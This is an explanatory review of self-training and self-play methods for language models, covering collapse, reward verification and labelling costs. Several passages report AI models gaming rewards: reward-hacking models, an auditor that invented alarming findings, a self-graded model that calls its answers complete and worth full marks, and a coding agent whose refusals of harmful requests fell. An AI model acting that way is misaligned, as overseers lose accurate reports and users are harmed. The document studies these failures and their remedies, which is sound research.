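An agent rewarded only for completing tasks has no reason to keep refusing some of them. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes training by how often each action is rewarded in each situation. If an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, completing it earns a reward in every situation, even when people would want the agent to stop. Under Absolute Zero's rules, a refusal would count as a badly formatted answer and earn −1.

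That can't be the whole explanation, because Absolute Zero trains on small programming puzzles, not harmful requests. A habit of attempting everything would have to carry over from the puzzles to those requests. Self-training might also weaken the model's earlier safety training, as fine-tuning on ordinary human-made data can. Comparing a model before and after self-training doesn't distinguish between these explanations or show that self-generated tasks are worse for safety than human-made ones.

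Agents can also become less safe without any change to their weights. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of practice on the human-written issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agent summarised strategies from its attempts and received the summaries in its later prompts. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, while the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. More than half of the lost refusals therefore didn't result in harmful code, but the rise is still large for an agent that had practised only on ordinary software repairs.

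In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote records of past actions and the feedback each had received, then gave them to seven leading models from 2025. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had scored well before but harmed the user or the business. In a medical example, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the 40 cases for this experiment, so the rate doesn't show how often this would happen in normal use.

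Results are less predictable when the model is its own grader. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a 2B Qwen model 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. These rewards reinforced very different habits across runs. Some models claimed to have feelings, one identified as the "Guardian Angel of China", and another learned to call its own answers complete and worth full marks. Many of the trained models also said yes to almost any question, so their claims to have feelings mean little. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project.

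### When cheating leads to other misbehaviour

Reward hacking can make a model more inclined to seek reward in general. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to exploit rewards. The test used short Python problems and measured only the models' choice of coding style, which had nothing to do with cheating. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

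The effects can also reach beyond coding. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. This is a form of emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to others. A self-play loop with an exploitable checker could reinforce the same kind of cheating, though the experiments didn't involve a model that wrote its own tasks.

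One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly permits the shortcut. A model that takes the shortcut is then following instructions, so training is less likely to reinforce a general habit of disobeying them. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

Changing the reward can also stop particular exploits. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately. One measured how concerning the findings were, and the other gave a pass or fail on models whose instructions contained a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established.

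A judge that compared two investigations of the same model gave a more robust reward. Rosu and Wang also filled half of each training batch with models that had no planted behaviour, which taught the auditor not to raise false alarms. After training, the auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Because the researchers knew which models contained a planted behaviour, the auditor's training had a ground truth that most self-play loops lack.

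Developers can also reward good conduct directly. OpenAI trained a model on mostly standard data plus a small share of tasks that reward traits such as truthfulness, and the model improved on a range of alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, but the effect was much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic training data may not have been good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

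Such tests can't fully settle whether the remedy works. If a model has learned to seek reward and predicts that the grader will reward honesty, it will answer honestly in training and score well on the tests. More training won't necessarily correct it, because a model that predicts the grader accurately gets as much reward as one that is honest for the intended reasons.

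## How much outside checking prevents collapse

A self-training loop with no outside check can collapse while its rewards rise, but checking everything brings back the cost that developers wanted to avoid. Egashira and colleagues needed a correct checker on every second update to prevent the worst collapse. Other experiments suggest that less checking can be enough if developers choose carefully what to check and what to do with the rest.

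### True answers for a fifth of the problems

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first tested whether wrong votes cause the collapse. They trained Qwen models by majority voting on about 17,000 mathematics problems, then repeated the training but ignored every problem where the vote was wrong. Training collapsed again with ordinary voting but stayed stable without the wrong votes. The votes' accuracy began falling before the models' scores did.

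Ignoring every wrong vote requires all the true answers. To decide which answers are worth paying for, Wang and colleagues measure how much a true answer would change the update:

gap = √ Σ (advantage with the true answer − advantage with the vote)²

where the sum covers all attempts at the problem. Suppose five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are also wrong, the true answer makes every advantage zero, and the gap is 2.83. The model no longer learns the mistake, but it has no success to learn from either. If the other three are right, the true answer reverses every advantage, and the gap is 5.66.

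Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so the method, CARE, trains two small networks to predict the gap from the model's internal activations, the lengths of its attempts and the split of the vote. For the 4B and 8B models, CARE uses the voted answer on the 25% of problems where the vote seems most reliable, obtains true answers for 20%, and discards the other 55%. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

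| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True answers for the 20% with the largest gaps, votes for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for all problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Random labels did little because they left most of the wrong votes uncorrected. If the vote is wrong on 40 of 100 problems, 20 random labels correct about eight of them, and the model still trains on 32 wrong answers. If all 20 labels went to problems where the vote was wrong, the model would train on 20 wrong answers.

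Much of CARE's benefit seems to come from discarding doubtful votes, not just from targeting. The method in the third row used the true answers to find the largest gaps, which CARE can only estimate, but it still did worse than CARE because it kept all the other votes. Random labels also worked better when the researchers dropped the unlabelled problems.

The 20% limit applies to each batch, and training went through the problems twice. If CARE chose different problems the second time, up to 40% of all the problems would need a true answer.

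### A proof for the winning answer

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu et al., 2026) uses a proof checker in place of human labels. The model attempts each problem eight times, and other models translate the problem and the most common answer into Lean and search for a proof. If they find one, the attempts with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Checking only the most common answer means that each problem needs only one proof search. Requiring a proof also removes most of the reward for stock answers such as 0, which will rarely be provable.

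A failed search is harder to interpret, because the answer may be wrong or the search may have missed a proof. When a search fails, JURY-RL sets aside the most common answer and rewards the other attempts according to how much they agree with each other. Suppose four attempts answer A, two answer B, one answers C and one answers D, and the search finds no proof of A. After GRPO's normalisation, each attempt that answered B gets an advantage of +1.46, those that answered C and D get −1.37, and those that answered A get −0.04. Training stops reinforcing A but moves the model towards B, which nobody has checked.

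The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, code and general tasks.

| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof check, no reward if the search fails | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| JURY-RL | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

One of the paper's controls casts doubt on the smaller differences. It rewarded the winning answer even when the search for a proof failed, which by the paper's formula is the same reward as majority voting. Yet the control scored 28.26 on the 1.7B model and 34.16 on the 7B model, 4 to 7 points lower than majority voting. Two runs with the same reward should give similar results, so either the runs vary by several points or the two set-ups differed in some other way. Chen and colleagues instead take the gap as evidence that rewarding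 unproved answers is harmful. The training curves are better evidence for the method, because accuracy rose steadily with JURY-RL.

The proof check also makes mistakes. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, mainly because a translation into Lean can differ from the original problem. It accepted 88.0% of the correct answers. A language model judge accepted 96.1% of the correct answers, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct.

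### A weak check as extra votes

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a 1.5B coding model checks each attempt by writing a short Python program to recompute the answer. An attempt passes if its answer matches the program's result. Each passing attempt gets five votes in TTRL's majority vote, and every other attempt gets one.

For a 1.5B Qwen mathematics model, the checker passed about 52% of correct attempts and 24% of wrong ones, and only 25.0% of the attempts it passed were correct. Together, these figures imply that about 13% of all attempts were correct, so a passing attempt was about twice as likely to be correct as an average one.

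Suppose five of ten attempts answer 113 and three give the correct answer, 204. Each attempt counts as one vote, or five if it passes the check. If one of the attempts that answered 113 and two of those that answered 204 pass, 113 gets 4 + 5 = 9 votes and 204 gets 1 + 10 = 11, so the correct answer wins.

A hard filter, which counts only passing attempts, relies too heavily on the checker. Suppose six attempts correctly answer 204 but fail the check, and one attempt answers 113 and passes. The hard filter picks 113, while weighted voting that counts a passing attempt as five votes picks 204 by six to five. The checker missed nearly half of the correct attempts, so a hard filter would often discard correct answers. In Liao and colleagues' tests, weights above 1 generally helped and moderate ones worked about equally well, but hard filtering made results worse.

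The weighted vote beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks, although most gains were only 1 to 5 points. The largest was on AIME 2024, where the mathematics model rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. That benchmark has 30 problems, so the model solved only one or two more. With 16 checked attempts per problem, it reached 20.0% and used 60% fewer tokens than TTRL did with 64 unchecked attempts.

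A checker can be too weak to help. In a separate test on a 0.5B model, a 0.5B checker lowered the average score from 15.7% with TTRL to 14.3%. The checker often copied the attempt's answer into a print statement, so running the program confirmed that answer even when it was wrong.

### Human examples that steer the task generator

These methods correct the grading, while *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* mainly tries to correct the tasks. It describes two kinds of drift in self-play: feedback strengthens the model's existing mistakes, and the proposer returns to a narrow range of familiar questions.

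Its method, R-Few, modifies R-Zero by adding up to five randomly chosen human examples to each of the proposer's prompts. Some prompts contain none, which leaves the proposer free to explore. The solver trains on both the proposer's questions and the human examples, which count double in its reward. A difficulty filter like R-Zero's selects from both.

The examples come from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions with answers. General-Reasoner, one of the comparisons, trained on the whole collection. SPICE used no human examples, but its proposer wrote questions and took answers from existing documents. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks.

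| Training | Human examples | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | None, but uses documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | About 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The 8B model did slightly better with 5% of the examples than General-Reasoner did with all of them, but the 4B model remained well behind. SPICE beat both versions of R-Few on the 4B model, so existing text can partly replace human examples.

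It isn't clear how much the steering contributed. No experiment gave the examples only to the proposer or only to the solver, and practising on thousands of correctly answered questions would probably help a solver even without steering. The solver trained for only 100 updates, so the results show that the plateau was delayed but don't show that a longer run would avoid collapse.

### What checking would cost for 10,000 tasks

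Suppose a developer has a model write 10,000 mathematics tasks, attempt each one eight times, and go through them once. An expert needs ten minutes to find a correct answer and charges $60 an hour, so each label costs $10. These prices are assumptions, but the quantities follow the experiments above.

| What to label | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed held-out test, never used for training | 200 | $2,000 |
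| An audit of 100 random tasks from every 1,000 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| The 20% of tasks where a label should change the update most | 2,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | 3,200 | $32,000 |

Labelling every task would cost $100,000. Following CARE, the developer would also train on the 2,500 tasks with the most reliable votes and discard the other 5,500. Discarding them wastes computing power but little human effort, since a model wrote them.

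The targeted labels can't replace the audit, because they come from tasks where the vote is probably wrong and would make the grading look worse than it is. The audit has to use the agent's current attempts, since error rates change during training. With a single true answer, a program can grade all eight attempts, which gives the accuracy of the vote and the current false-positive and false-negative rates. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting these error rates at the start and end of training. They also recommend recording which problems the model can solve, because averages can hide losses. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues that they cite, three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

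The variety of the tasks, their length, and the number of different answers to each task can also be measured without labels. No study has tracked all of these signals in the same run, so the order of the warnings is partly a guess.

1. **Less variety** will probably appear first. In R-Zero, the variety of question wording fell by more than 40% in the first 50 updates. It then seemed to recover, but only because the questions had become much longer, so variety and length have to be read together. The number of different answers also fell quickly under majority voting. This signal is ambiguous, because answers converge when a model is learning well too.
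2. **Less accurate votes or rewards** in the audit are the first clear warning. In one majority-voting run by He and colleagues, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 updates.
3. **A lower held-out score** comes last, when the damage has already happened.

Two audits of 100 tasks each can differ by about 14 percentage points in accuracy by chance, so they would detect a fall from 80% to 48% but not one from 80% to 75%. If the model's answers are converging while its audited accuracy falls by more than 14 points, the developer should pause training, return to an earlier version of the model, and label more of the current tasks.

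A clean result wouldn't show that a longer run is safe. At 64 tasks per update, this run would last only about 156 updates.

### Why agents would cost more

None of these four methods has been shown to prevent collapse in an agent that acts over many steps. CARE was tested on mathematics and logic puzzles with models of up to 8B parameters, and JURY-RL on mathematics with models of up to 7B. The weighted vote was tested on mathematics and simple logic puzzles with models of up to 4B, and R-Few on question answering with 4B and 8B models.

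The choice of models is narrow too. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, one Qwen mathematics model could complete the text of more than half of them, which suggests that they were in its pretraining data. A smaller model from the same family produced the largest gain from weighted votes.

The costs above also depend on having one true answer that can grade every attempt at a task. If an agent has to book a trip or reorganise files, a person may need to inspect each attempt. Checking eight attempts at each of the 2,000 targeted tasks would take 16,000 reviews, or $160,000 at $10 each. A developer could instead group attempts that leave the website or files in the same final state and check one from each group, but these studies didn't test that.

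Liao and colleagues tried letting the model run code during its attempts, while majority voting still set the rewards. This did worse than ordinary TTRL. They suggest that mistakes in using the tool became mixed with mistakes in reasoning, and the vote reinforced both.
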